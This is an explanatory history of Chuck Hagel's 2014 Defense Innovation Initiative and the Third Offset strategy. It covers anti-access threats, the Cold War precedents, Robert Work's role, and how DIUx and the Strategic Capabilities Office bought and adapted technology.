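# Chuck Hagel's 2014 Defense Innovation Initiative and the launch of the Third Offset strategy

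## Why the Pentagon wanted a new military advantage by 2014

On 15 November 2014, US Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel announced the Defense Innovation Initiative, a department-wide programme, at a forum in Simi Valley, California. He expected it to grow into a "third offset strategy" that would seek a new technological advantage over China and Russia. The United States had sought such an advantage over the Soviet Union with the first two offset strategies.

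An offset strategy makes up for an opponent's military advantage by competing in a different area, usually technology, instead of matching it in kind. For example, a country that faces twice as many tanks as it owns may build better anti-tank missiles rather than more tanks. In 2014, the Pentagon was worried more about the range of its rivals' weapons than about their number. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Pentagon's Joint History Office, traces the strategy to US planners' belief that China and Russia had built up long-range missiles and air defences while the United States was focused on Iraq and Afghanistan. Those weapons made it much harder for the United States even to get its forces to a war in Asia or Europe.

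### Missiles, bases and carriers

In a war near China, American aircraft would fly mainly from airfields in the region and from aircraft carriers. Because airfields don't move, an opponent can record their coordinates in peacetime, using commercial satellite images if necessary. In *Meeting the Anti-Access and Area-Denial Challenge*, Krepinevich, Watts and Work (2003) argued that even a moderate number of ballistic and cruise missiles could then put such bases at risk. They expected later opponents to learn from Iraq, which lost two wars after letting US forces assemble nearby undisturbed.

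A carrier moves, so it is harder to hit than a fixed target. The attacker needs sensors to find and track the ship, a communications network to pass its position to a missile crew, and a missile that can correct its course in flight. China was assembling all of these. Work and Brimley (2014) wrote in *20YY* that Chinese ballistic missiles could already reach US bases throughout East Asia, as well as carrier groups inside the "second island chain", an arc of islands that runs south from Japan through Guam. To hit a carrier, every part of the system has to work while US forces jam and attack it. But a commander who can't count on the system failing has reason to keep the carrier far away.

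Most US combat aircraft were short-range fighters. To strike from far away, they would have to refuel on the way and then enter airspace covered by modern surface-to-air missiles. Krepinevich, Watts and Work had judged in 2003 that Russian-designed missiles of the S-300 and S-400 class left the US Navy with no apparent means of striking important inland targets until the F-35 stealth fighter entered service. By the early 2010s, according to Gentile and colleagues, China's air defences could threaten aircraft hundreds of miles off its coast. Martinage (2014) added in *Toward a New Offset Strategy* that the satellites US forces depend on for navigation, communications and reconnaissance were no longer safe from attack.

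The Pentagon calls such a combination anti-access/area denial, or A2/AD. Krepinevich and colleagues define anti-access as keeping US forces out of a theatre of war altogether, and area denial as limiting what they can do within the smaller area that the opponent controls. Martinage's definition of anti-access also includes slowing a deployment or pushing it back to more distant bases, which is much easier than keeping US forces out.

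Russia had made similar improvements in air defence and in accurate long-range missiles. Robert Work, Hagel's deputy and a co-author of both the 2003 study and *20YY*, later told Manea (2018), in *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence*, that each country had built a powerful network of this kind around its own territory. Work thought either country could also use its network as cover to coerce its neighbours or threaten US allies.

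All of this depends on guided munitions, which are bombs, shells or missiles that steer themselves to their targets. Unguided weapons miss by more as the range grows. When American B-17s bombed from high altitude in the Second World War, half their bombs fell more than 3,300 feet from the aim point, so air forces sent hundreds of aircraft to destroy one factory. A guided weapon is about as accurate at its longest range as at its shortest, so a small force that has them can defeat a larger one that does not, and do so from a distance. The United States was the first to adopt guided weapons widely. Work and Brimley put the guided share of American munitions at under 10 per cent in the 1991 Gulf War and nearly 65 per cent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

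The US usually went to war by gathering its forces at a few big ports, airfields and carriers. This was reasonably safe as long as no major opponent could respond with similar guided munitions. The spread of these weapons narrowed the American lead and also made gathering forces this way a weakness. Once China and Russia could fire dense, accurate salvos of their own, the ports, airfields and carriers became the best targets in the theatre, and an attacker had only to fire more missiles than the defences could stop.

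It is less certain how far guided munitions had spread. Gentile and colleagues report that Work started in 2014 from the premise that Russia and China had reached parity with the United States in these weapons. He was more careful in public, saying in January 2015 that the United States still had a shrinking lead. He told Manea that there was rough parity, perhaps only near Russian and Chinese territory. The RAND historians treat this view as a perception among planners and did not check it against intelligence assessments. The view also came in large part from a small circle, since Krepinevich, Watts, Work and Martinage all wrote for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank.

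### The two Cold War precedents

In an article for Defense One (2014), Hagel cited President Eisenhower's "New Look" of the 1950s and a Pentagon research programme of the 1970s as precedents for the new initiative. Advocates of the Third Offset later called them the First and Second Offsets. Both responded to the Soviet army in Europe.

When Eisenhower took office in 1953, the Soviet Union had nearly three times the ground forces of the United States and its main allies. In Work and Palomeros's *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (2015), Work counts 175 Soviet divisions and says Eisenhower thought the West would need 92 to have any chance of checking them. Eisenhower believed that a force of 92 divisions would cripple the American economy, and the European allies, still rebuilding after the war, could not or would not fill the gap.

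The administration set out its answer in NSC 162/2, a National Security Council paper of October 1953. The United States would keep a smaller conventional force in Europe and rely on its ability to inflict "massive retaliatory damage" with nuclear weapons, on the battlefield and against the Soviet homeland. Soviet leaders presumably valued their own survival and their state's, so the threat should deter them from invading. As Martinage points out, the policy also required ready forces that could deter an attack or meet its first stage. Still, the New Look let Eisenhower spend less than previously planned.

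The threat of massive retaliation was credible only while the Soviet Union could not respond in kind. As Soviet nuclear forces grew and became harder to destroy, an American president who answered a limited attack with nuclear weapons would have invited a nuclear response. Admiral Robert Carney, the chief of naval operations, warned the National Security Council as early as January 1955 that it would be unsound to fit all US forces to a single concept of warfare. European governments also worried because their countries would probably suffer most in a nuclear exchange. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy replaced the policy with "Flexible Response", which added options short of massive retaliation. By the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union had reached nuclear parity and had spent heavily on conventional forces while the United States fought in Vietnam.

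In the summer of 1973 the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, began the Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program, a study of ways to respond to a Warsaw Pact attack without resorting early to nuclear weapons. It recommended conventional weapons that would land almost exactly on their targets. The Arab-Israeli war that October, in which losses in armoured units reached 50 per cent, made the need more urgent. From 1977 Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, and William Perry, the under secretary for research and engineering, turned the idea into a programme of precision weapons, better sensors and stealth aircraft, which are hard for radar to detect. Perry told Congress in 1978 that precision weapons could strengthen deterrence "without having to compete tank for tank".

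Soviet plans called for an attack in successive waves, or echelons, with the later ones ready to pour through any gap the first opened. NATO therefore had to hit the later echelons before they arrived. Brown and Perry assigned DARPA to combine the new technologies in a project called Assault Breaker. Its airborne radar would look far behind the front and find tanks as they massed. A command post would turn the radar data into targets, and ground-launched missiles would scatter small anti-tank munitions over the column. DARPA demonstrated the system successfully in 1982 at White Sands, New Mexico.

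That same year the US Army published a doctrine to match, AirLand Battle. Work told Manea that under this doctrine corps commanders would attack the echelons 72 hours away, division commanders would attack those 24 hours away, and battalion commanders would fight at the front, all at the same time. According to Work, Marshal Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, declared in 1984 that such weapons could achieve roughly the same battlefield effects as tactical nuclear weapons.

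The Carter-era work fitted within existing budgets, according to Gentile and colleagues, but the large modernisation that followed was expensive, and US defence spending rose by more than 40 per cent in real terms between 1980 and 1986. The United States used the new weapons and doctrine against Iraq in 1991, but never against Soviet forces. A US-led coalition defeated Iraq's army, the fourth largest in the world, within six weeks. Work told Manea that the easy victory alarmed Russia and China, and that each then set out to build the same kind of force.

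### The Pentagon in 2014

The United States was under little pressure to look for a successor over the following two decades. It had no comparable opponent in the 1990s, and after the attacks of September 2001 the armed forces turned to fighting insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq. Robert Gates, defense secretary from 2006 to 2011, cancelled the Army's largest modernisation programme, Future Combat Systems, and stopped the Air Force's work on a new stealth bomber. One of several reasons for the Army cancellation was that such expensive projects did little for the wars then under way. By the time Hagel spoke in Simi Valley, the country had been at war for thirteen years. Admiral James Winnefeld, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later told the RAND historians that the military had "stuck its head in the sand" about other possible adversaries.

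The Pentagon was also short of money. The Budget Control Act of 2011 capped federal spending and enforced the caps through automatic cuts known as sequestration. Hagel had warned at the same Simi Valley library a year before the announcement that sequestration was harming readiness, as Garamone reported in *Hagel focuses on readiness at Reagan Library Speech*. According to *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014), a bulletin of the American Institute of Physics, Hagel put the possible cost at almost $1 trillion over ten years, and the automatic cuts could return in fiscal year 2016. Work said in Work and Palomeros that the Pentagon had cut $790 billion from its planned spending between the 2012 and 2015 budgets. That figure measures cuts to planned spending, so it overstates how far yearly spending fell, but the services had built their programmes around those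 plans. According to Breaking Defense's *Hagel To Unveil Counters To China, Russia*, Chinese defence spending was officially due to grow by more than 12 per cent in 2014, compared with almost no American growth for three years.

In February and March 2014, Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine and annexed it. The annexation strengthened the case of US officials who had been warning of a return to competition between great powers. But when the Pentagon reviewed its budget that autumn, it asked whether Crimea, the Islamic State's advance in Iraq and the Ebola outbreak in West Africa had invalidated the assumptions behind its current strategy. Work said the answer was "no, at least not yet".

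China was the more delicate subject because the Obama administration wanted its cooperation on North Korea and other regional problems, and many officials still expected trade and diplomacy to draw it into the existing order. Doubts had grown since January 2011, when the Chinese military tested a new stealth fighter, the J-20, while Gates was visiting Beijing. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, had set up the Strategic Capabilities Office in 2012 partly to find quick answers to Chinese weapons. An aide to Work recalled that by 2014 US Pacific Command was suggesting that it lacked the basic tools to fight China. Yet intelligence reports still presented China both as a competitor and as something less. Gentile and colleagues report that Work and others complained that the White House would not accept the words "potential adversary" for China until the end of the administration.

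### Robert Work and *20YY*

Work had been thinking about such a rival for more than a decade. He retired from the Marine Corps as a colonel in 2001, after 27 years as an artillery officer, and then joined CSBA. Between 1995 and 2000, CSBA had helped the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that studies long-term military competition, run a series of war games called *Future Warfare 20XX*. The games set the United States against a large opponent, modelled on a rising China, whose guided munitions were about as good as American ones. Players came away convinced that attack would tend to beat defence in such a war and that forces would need stealth to survive.

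Work left CSBA in 2009 to become under secretary of the Navy, the service's second-highest civilian post, where he pressed for more spending on unmanned systems. In 2013 he became chief executive of another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). On 22 January 2014, CNAS published *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*, by Work and his colleague Shawn Brimley. The title refers to the earlier games and leaves the year blank to avoid arguments about dates.

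Work and Brimley argued that the United States could not wait out the spread of guided munitions. They expected battlefields to become deadlier while the rising cost of personnel and of crewed aircraft and ships shrank the American force, perhaps until it was too small to win. Numbers would matter again, and unmanned systems were the affordable way to get them. Advances in computing and artificial intelligence were making these systems cheaper and less dependent on human operators. Much of this technology came from commercial firms, not from military laboratories as in the Cold War, so other countries could buy it too. Work and Brimley rejected the 1990s hope that better information would remove the uncertainty of war, and they thought direct war with an advanced state fairly unlikely because of nuclear weapons. CNAS, which published *20YY* and so had reason to praise it, later called it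 the intellectual foundation of the Third Offset. Ten months before Hagel's announcement, the report had already argued for autonomy, which became the strategy's main bet.

Work took the term "offset" from Paul Kaminski, who had led the development of stealth under Perry and who described the two Cold War offsets in a video that went online the day CNAS published *20YY*. Work watched the video and talked to Kaminski, and after learning that the White House planned to nominate him as deputy secretary of defense, he also sought out Perry. He returned to the Pentagon on 1 May 2014 and spent the summer and autumn studying Chinese and Russian forces. He then made his case to Hagel in a classified briefing. Hagel's special assistant, Kathryn Harris, recalled that the briefing directly prompted the November announcement.

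## Hagel's speech and memo of November 2014

Kaminski's video let Work present his plan as the next step in a series. According to Gentile and colleagues, Kaminski did not number the earlier efforts but described one "offset strategy" that the United States had used twice, and Work said that talking to him afterwards supplied the narrative "hook" for the new plan. The 1970s interested Work most. His aide Greg Grant thought that period much resembled their own, since in both the US military was coming out of a long war and had fallen behind on modernisation.

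Besides Perry and Kaminski, Work consulted Andrew Marshall, the director of the Office of Net Assessment. All three agreed that the United States would soon lose the technological lead it had held since the Second World War. They had helped to create the strategy that Work wanted to repeat, so their agreement is weak evidence that it would succeed again.

Grant recalled that Work also drew practical lessons from the 1970s. Senior leaders had to drive the change, aim it at a specific military problem, and start small. Perry could not order the Air Force to drop everything for guided munitions, because the services had large inventories and had committed money years ahead. He improved the technology step by step until the services accepted it.

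In June 2014 Work, Grant and another aide, Ylli Bajraktari, drew up five lines of effort. The first was to change U.S. policy to treat China and Russia as strategic competitors and possible adversaries instead of potential partners. The others were new operational concepts (ideas about how forces would fight a campaign), a search for new technologies, more wargaming, and a way to decide which weapons to reveal for deterrence and which to hide for use in war.

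Hagel first described the plan in public on 3 September 2014 in Newport, Rhode Island, in his "Defense Innovation Days" opening keynote (2014) to a regional defence-industry group. He said he had asked Work to develop "a third, game-changing offset strategy" and that Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, would soon convene a new Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program (LRRDPP). Fryer-Biggs (2014), in *Pentagon's new technology strategy takes shape*, traced the plan to Work's arrival. Hagel also warned that the United States could no longer take its dominance at sea, in the air and in space for granted. At a later U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the opening speaker called this warning a "stunning admission". Two of the four witnesses were Martinage and Brimley, who had already published on the subject for CSBA and CNAS.

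The warning was milder than that reaction suggests, since Hagel had told the same audience that the United States still held a decisive edge over any potential adversary. His language was stronger by November. The Foreign Policy Association quotes him as writing in his memo that American dominance in key areas of warfare "is eroding". Hagel gave no figures for the change in either speech.

### The speech in Simi Valley

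Hagel launched the Defense Innovation Initiative on 15 November at the Reagan National Defense Forum. The published text, *A Game-Changing Third Offset Strategy* (Hagel, 2014), begins with the threat from Russian and Chinese military modernisation, including long-range missiles, advanced aircraft, submarines and weapons against satellites and computer networks. Hagel worried most about power projection, the ability to move aircraft, ships, troops and supplies quickly across oceans. Without it, he argued, allies and adversaries would begin to doubt American commitments, deterrence would weaken, and far more Americans could die in a war.

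He then said the initiative would look for technology especially in robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and advanced manufacturing, including 3D printing. Breaking Defense's *Hagel Lists Key Technologies For US Military; Launches 'Offset Strategy'* (2014) explained how the five fields fit together. Remotely controlled drones need many operators and a constant radio link, which an opponent can jam or hack. A machine that makes more of its own decisions needs fewer operators and less radio contact. Without a crew to carry and protect, it can also be small and cheap enough to use in swarms. Big-data software would sort the intelligence that rooms full of analysts were then watching on screens, and 3D printers could make small drones for a particular mission or spare parts aboard a ship.

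This is close to the force that Work and Brimley had described in *20YY*. Breaking Defense noticed that Hagel had left out cyber and electronic warfare, hypersonic weapons, undersea warfare and long-range strike. The last two bear most directly on the vulnerability of bases and carriers. Their absence from the speech did not mean the Pentagon would neglect them, though, and it had good reason to keep some priorities secret.

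Hagel conceded that the Pentagon "no longer has exclusive access to the most cutting-edge technology" and could no longer control its development as it once had. Many of the technologies he wanted now came from outside the Pentagon's laboratories and traditional contractors. In Newport he had named robotics, advanced computing, miniaturisation and 3D printing as fields where much of the important work was commercial. The November list was almost the same, so the Pentagon was looking for its new advantage largely in fields it did not control. Hagel responded by seeking proposals from companies and universities that did not usually work with the military.

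Much of the rest of the speech was about money. Hagel said that budget pressure would probably stop the United States from enlarging its forces or outspending its rivals on existing kinds of weapons, and he offered innovation as the alternative. Innovation would also need money, and he warned of a gap of more than $70 billion in the Future Years Defense Program, the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, for 2016 to 2020. The gap would open if Congress kept refusing to close bases, retire old aircraft and slow the growth of military pay while the Pentagon faced new costs for nuclear forces, space and modernisation. It equalled what the Navy planned to spend on all its battle force ships over the same five years, and it excluded the effects of any return of sequestration. Hagel gave no sum for the initiative itself and said only that its effect on the budget would grow as it matured. AIP pointed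 out that a recent administration request had cut basic defence research by 6.9 per cent and applied research by 4.0 per cent.

Three days later, Carafano (2014) complained in *Hagel Doesn't Get It* that Hagel had given a speech about "planning to have a plan". This description was accurate, although Hagel had not claimed to have a finished strategy. Work's former colleagues were friendlier but had similar doubts. Ben FitzGerald of CNAS told Breaking Defense that the speech was "an early statement of intent, not a final product". He wondered whether the emphasis on autonomy would lead to an unmanned aircraft in place of the next crewed fighter, or only to a few more versions of the Switchblade, a small drone. Brimley said the next few months would show whether the budget would reflect the rhetoric.

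Nine days after the speech, President Obama announced Hagel's resignation. Analysts quoted in CNAS's *After Hagel Exit, Innovation Drives Expected to Continue at Pentagon* (2014) credited Hagel with giving Work, his deputy, political cover for an idea that was not Hagel's own. FitzGerald and Brimley (2014) dated the preparation of the initiative to Work's confirmation as deputy secretary. The initiative's survival therefore depended more on Work, who stayed in office, than on Hagel.

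### The memo and the bodies behind it

Hagel signed the memo on the day of the speech and addressed it to the Pentagon's senior leaders. He announced a department-wide effort to keep American military superiority and improve business operations. AIP quotes its six lines of work:

- **Leadership:** find new ways to develop managers and leaders.
- **Technology:** use a new LRRDPP to identify, develop and field breakthrough systems.
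- **Wargaming:** develop and test alternative ways to reach strategic objectives.
- **Operational concepts:** explore how to use resources to greater effect against new threats.
- **Participation:** bring in more of the department, including the policy, acquisition and intelligence staffs, the Joint Chiefs and the services.
- **Business practices:** look for efficiencies through internal reviews and comparison with outside organisations.

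The memo took technology, wargaming and operational concepts from Work's June list. Its six points did not include his proposal to treat China and Russia as competitors, which was the most controversial part of his plan because the White House still objected to calling China a potential adversary. The memo added leadership training and business practices. These changes probably made it easier for the whole department to accept, but they made it harder to tell which military problem the initiative was supposed to solve.

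The LRRDPP was to do the technical work. Its 1970s namesake had helped turn the Pentagon towards precision weapons, and Work wanted to recreate it. Hagel said the new programme would invite experts from inside and outside government to "start with a clean sheet of paper". They would identify what the Pentagon should develop over the next three to five years, though the programme's overall horizon was a decade and beyond. Most of what it did remains classified, so outsiders can't judge how good its choices were.

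The Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel (ACDP) was to steer the initiative. Work led it with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at first Admiral Winnefeld, and Stephanie O'Sullivan, the second-ranking official in US intelligence. About 15 to 20 people usually attended its quarterly meetings, including representatives of the services and the regional commands. The panel was meant to get the services and commands working on the same problems and to connect projects that might otherwise have stayed separate. O'Sullivan found it useful because it gave the intelligence agencies a clearer idea of what the Pentagon wanted from them. Work was also to report to Hagel every quarter, according to ASMC, the society of US military comptrollers. Hagel left office on 17 February 2015, about when the first report would have been due.

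Many members of the panel came only because of who was running it. Hagel's assistant Kathryn Harris recalled that some leaders "figured they could just wait this out", and one participant remembered Winnefeld telling a meeting in March 2015 that waiting would be a mistake. Christine Wormuth, another member, dreaded the meetings at first and compared them to being told to eat vegetables, but later saw their importance. These accounts of changed minds come from interviews years later, by which time Wormuth was a programme director at RAND and oversaw the history.

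Work gave the panel three demonstration projects to show what the new approach could do. The first used artificial intelligence to help analysts search satellite images for signs of North Korean missiles. The second was a centre where the military and intelligence agencies shared information about space and practised running US satellites under attack. It became the National Space Defense Center in 2017. The third was Project Maven, which applied artificial intelligence to drone video.

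A working group called the Breakfast Club prepared the panel's business. Its members were mostly lieutenant colonels, colonels and civilians of similar rank with direct access to their bosses. They met at 8:30 on two Wednesdays a month, apparently without breakfast or coffee. They coordinated the tasks the panel assigned, worked through drafts and suggested agendas, and checked Work's speeches and some of his briefings to Congress. Bajraktari estimated that a third of them believed in the Third Offset at the start, a third were sceptical but curious, and a third were there under orders. The group had no power to move money or cancel programmes, but it gave Work a network of allies in offices across the department.

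### The argument from history

Hagel said the United States had twice made up for a Soviet advantage during the Cold War by joining new technology to new ways of fighting. He argued that the resulting lead was eroding as other countries acquired similar weapons, so the United States needed a third effort of the same kind. A week later, he wrote in Defense One that it could have "the same long-term impact these previous strategies did".

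The erosion of the U.S. military lead was a reason to act, but it supported a third offset in particular only if the first two had worked and the conditions that made them work still held in 2014.

Nobody in the Eisenhower administration called its policy the First Offset. Harold Brown and a few others spoke of an offset in the 1970s, but the numbered labels came later, mostly from people who were arguing for the third. Labeling policies in hindsight makes it easy to choose two apparent successes and leave out the failures, though it doesn't make the history false. Hagel also simplified events by crediting Brown and Perry with establishing the original LRRDPP, which DARPA had begun four years before they took office.

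The account of earlier offsets left out several failures. In the late 1950s the US Army reorganised its divisions for a nuclear battlefield, with a doctrine that relied on weapons it did not yet have, and by the early 1960s it had abandoned the design. In the 1990s the Pentagon embraced a "Revolution in Military Affairs" based on precision weapons and computer networks, and several of the modernisation programmes that followed faltered. Like the earlier offsets, these efforts combined new technology with new ideas about war, so they belong in any estimate of how likely a third offset was to succeed. Robert Work could fairly answer that the programmes of the 1990s were not aimed at a particular opponent, whereas he was planning against specific Chinese and Russian weapons, much as Perry had planned against Soviet tanks.

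It is also hard to show that the two precedents succeeded. The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, but that could be because deterrence worked or because Soviet leaders never meant to attack. For this reason, Gentile and colleagues conclude that the Third Offset rested on an understanding of history "that cannot be proven". Marshall had thought in 1972 that American modernisation could also force the Soviet Union to spend more than its economy could easily bear. If that pressure accounts for part of the success, the precedent is less useful against China, whose defence budget was growing quickly.

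Supporters of the 1970s programme often cite the 1991 Gulf War, the first large test of its weapons. Perry wrote soon afterwards that the war had shown a "revolutionary advance" in American military capability. Later researchers gave more weight to the weakness of the Iraqi army and to the coalition's unity, leadership and supplies. The war is good evidence that guided weapons and stealth aircraft worked in combat, but much weaker evidence that they would have stopped the Warsaw Pact. It is weaker still as evidence of how they would perform against an opponent with its own guided missiles.

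The earlier offset efforts had made up for Soviet numbers, but in 2014 the Pentagon was worried about China and Russia because they had copied American strengths. Trying to get ahead of rivals who have similar weapons is closer to an ordinary arms race than to an offset, unless they can't easily match the new technology. Yet in November 2015 Work still described an offset as an advantage over adversaries "who might outnumber you", according to a transcript on the Pentagon's website.

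The shift to commercial technology made a lasting lead harder to imagine. For decades after the Second World War, the US government had funded much of the most advanced research and could use export controls to keep the results from its opponents. Matt Turpin, an aide to Winnefeld, illustrated the change with Teddy Ruxpin, a talking toy bear of the 1980s, which he said the government had barred from export to the Soviet Union because engineers there might have learned from its electronics. By the mid-2010s, Chinese factories would have supplied the parts. American companies had also moved factories and laboratories to China, where the Chinese government could demand trade secrets in return for access to the market. Hackers linked to China had stolen data from US defence contractors. One senior official told the RAND historians that pulling ahead was "nearly impossible if the Chinese were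 in the car with us".

Hagel had mentioned the commercial shift. But asking technology companies for proposals could only help the Pentagon get their products, not stop China from getting them too. To gain an advantage from technology that both sides could buy, the United States would have to adopt it faster or use it better.

Hagel's best reply, made in the speech, was that "the critical innovation" of the earlier efforts had been to combine new systems with new operational concepts. If so, the United States could still gain an advantage with technology that others also had. Hasik argued in *Beyond the Third Offset* that the Third Offset remained largely a technology strategy "despite official insistence to the contrary". The launch supports his view, since Hagel named five fields of technology and no operational concept. Work also said repeatedly in later remarks that he regarded "Third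 Offset" as shorthand for the LRRDPP. However, the 1970s effort also began with a search for technology, and the Army published AirLand Battle nine years later. An operational concept for the Third Offset could still follow, but none existed in November 2014.

Some participants defended the story on other grounds. O'Sullivan said that Work hoped to inspire colleagues and "give them permission to think outside the lines". What O'Sullivan called the "myth" of the earlier offsets was useful for that. Gentile and colleagues compare it to the regimental legends that help hold military units together, and consider its accuracy irrelevant. This reasonably defends the story as a way to get a large bureaucracy moving, but Hagel also offered it as a reason to expect results, and for that purpose its accuracy matters a great deal.

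The name "Third Offset" also caused trouble. In January 2015, Work said in a speech carried by Small Wars Journal that "offset strategies", in the plural, was perhaps more accurate. At a Brookings (2016) event, the host, Michael O'Hanlon, said that some people disliked the term because they didn't want to have to teach a history lesson. Work joked that he and O'Hanlon were the only ones who liked it. He later told the RAND historians that he should have kept the name Defense Innovation Initiative, or possibly LRRDPP, because it might have provoked less resistance.

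## Ash Carter's two channels: DIUx and the Strategic Capabilities Office

Work's panel steered the initiative, but other offices had to find the technology and turn it into something troops could use. Gentile and colleagues report that Work divided this job among three offices by time horizon. DARPA looked 20 or more years ahead. The Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO) combined existing weapons in new ways to produce capabilities within five to ten years. Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), which opened in Silicon Valley in August 2015, looked for commercial technology that troops could use soon.

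DARPA was decades older than the Third Offset. Ashton Carter founded the other two, SCO as deputy secretary in 2012 and DIUx after he succeeded Hagel in February 2015. In *Secretary of Defense Speech* (2016), Carter instead divided the work by where the technology comes from. The Pentagon's laboratories create it, DIUx brings it in from outside, and SCO finds new uses for what the military already owns. His division fits the record better than Work's timetable, since SCO tested one of its best-known projects less than four years after Carter founded the office.

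### From the Drell Lecture to the relaunch

Carter announced DIUx in April 2015 in the Drell Lecture at Stanford University, where he had recently taught. According to the Department of Defense's *Carter Seeks Tech-sector Partnerships for Innovation*, he described a unit, staffed partly by local military reservists, that would scout for new technology and build relationships with companies. It would help startups find work with the Pentagon only "down the road."

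Frank Kendall, the head of acquisition, assigned a small team to set up DIUx. The team included his aide Maynard Holliday, who had lived and worked in Silicon Valley. They rented space in Mountain View and hired the design firm that had worked for Facebook and Google. Holliday told the RAND historians that he didn't want "a Dilbert cubical farm with lots of security".

The obvious model for DIUx was In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit venture capital firm that the CIA created in 1999. In-Q-Tel rewrites classified intelligence problems as unclassified ones that startups can work on, then invests in promising companies in return for a share of them. Holliday's team wanted to copy the rewriting, but had heard that giving up a share put some companies off. Kendall and Stephen Welby, the assistant secretary for research and engineering, therefore chose contracts. DIUx would pay a company to meet a specific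 need without taking a share of it. It could also offer faster patent reviews for urgently needed technology, introductions to the big defence contractors, and the use of military test ranges.

A venture investor can back a company before the military has any use for its product, and profits if the company succeeds with other customers. An office that offers contracts for specific needs has to find someone in the military who wants the product now. Carter also pursued the venture model, announcing a pilot project with In-Q-Tel in the same lecture. According to Carter's *Submitted Statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee* (2016), the budget request for fiscal year 2017 included $40 million for that pilot, nearly as much as the $45 million for DIUx.

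DIUx had a weak first year. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, DIUx spent this phase mainly building connections with industry. Startups had limited use for a Pentagon office that could introduce them to people but had little money to spend. George Duchak, the first director, reported to Welby, not Carter. In May 2016, nine months after the office opened, Carter replaced Duchak with Raj Shah, who came from a cybersecurity company. Shah reported directly to Carter and had a budget and freedom of action that Duchak had lacked. DIUx also expanded to Boston, Austin and Washington.

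### How DIUx made a purchase

The relaunched office adopted a new way of buying, which GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) describes in detail. The office relied on "other transaction agreements", contracts generally exempt from federal procurement rules. Congress had authorized them in 1994 for obtaining commercial research.

Shah refused to start a purchase without a military customer who had both a problem and money, reasoning that a need nobody would pay for "wasn't a real priority". DIUx staff then checked whether companies already sold something that might help. If so, they published a short description of the problem and accepted responses for about ten days. Companies could send no more than five pages or 15 slides, instead of the long proposal an ordinary solicitation would have required. DIUx and the customer invited the most promising companies to pitch, asked the best of those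 for full proposals, and negotiated a contract.

The company then had 12 to 24 months to build and test a prototype. If the prototype worked and companies had competed for the contract to build it, the military could order production from the same company without a second competition.

Shah told the RAND historians that contracts came an average of 60 days after the solicitation, and that DIUx expected delivery within six months. DIUx and the customer shared the cost. In Shah's example, DIUx contributed $1 million and one of the armed services contributed $2 million.

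One of these purchases began with the Navy SEALs, who hoped for stronger body armour because the first person to enter a building on kill-or-capture missions was often wounded or killed. Better armour proved impractical, so DIUx steered them to five engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The engineers built a small drone that could fly into a room, map it rapidly with lasers and show where people were. They also worked out a tactic in which one drone blew open the door and a second went in to scan. The contract was worth $1.5 million, and Shah said the technology was ready "within a few months".

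The SEALs had asked for a product, and DIUx had gone back to the problem behind the request. The main advantage of publishing problems instead of specifications is that companies can propose things the customer has not thought of. It is less clear how much the drone helped, because the RAND account relies on Shah and doesn't include the number of drones the SEALs used or any change in their casualties.

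### The contracts and what became of them

GAO counted 450 prototype agreements between fiscal years 2016 and 2023, worth about $1.7 billion. More than 90 per cent of the money came from the customers, a much larger share than in Shah's example. The Air Force, for instance, paid all of the $52.2 million for two designs of a more fuel-efficient aircraft. DIUx (called DIU since 2018) sometimes filled gaps with its own money. It paid almost 65 per cent of one agreement in a project to detect interference with satellite navigation because one customer didn't have the money ready.

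DIU reported that 62 of the agreements had led to production contracts. This is 14 per cent of the total, but some companies were still working on their prototypes, and DIU often paid several companies to try different solutions to the same problem. Of the projects in which at least one company had finished, 51 per cent led to production. DIU officials told GAO that this was a reasonable level of risk. A prototype that works may still not reach production because the military office that wants it can't secure long-term funding.

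A production contract doesn't guarantee wide use, either. The 62 successes had a combined ceiling of more than $5.5 billion, but a ceiling is the most the military can spend under a contract, and it may spend far less. Production can also come late. Two companies finished prototypes of a small undersea drone for the Navy in 2019, and one of them got a production contract in 2023. Defense Daily reported that DIU's spending on commercial companies more than doubled in fiscal year 2023, to $502.5 million, while the number of products that reached military users fell from 17 to 10. Prototypes take a year or more, so that drop is weak evidence about the contracts DIU signed in 2023. But the larger budget did not quickly get more products to troops.

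DIU was also slower than Shah's account suggests. It aimed to sign a contract within 60 to 90 days of receiving a company's proposal, but GAO found that 85 per cent of awards missed the 90-day limit and that the average was about 172 days. That may still be quick for the Pentagon, but it is a long wait for a startup that needs the money. GAO's figures run to 2023, so Shah may have been describing a faster early period.

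The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked GAO to assess whether DIU was getting commercial technology into use on a large scale. GAO found that DIU had limited means of knowing. Three of its five performance goals before 2023 lacked consistent targets, including the goal of getting new capabilities to troops. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) found that the Pentagon as a whole also does not track information it would need to judge whether such agreements work as intended. Pentagon officials acknowledged that the agreements allow less oversight of costs than standard contracts. The Pentagon therefore can't yet show that DIU's method gives better results than ordinary buying, even if many companies and customers prefer it.

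### SCO and the reuse of old weapons

SCO started with weapons the military already had. A modified missile can use existing launchers, crews and production lines, so it should reach the forces sooner and more cheaply than a new one. Will Roper, the physicist Carter chose to run the office, gave weapons new missions, combined separate systems, or added commercial parts. For the "arsenal plane", SCO planned to fill an old bomber with missiles and have newer fighters fly ahead to find the targets. Another project put cameras and sensors like those in smartphones on a small guided bomb to help it find its target.

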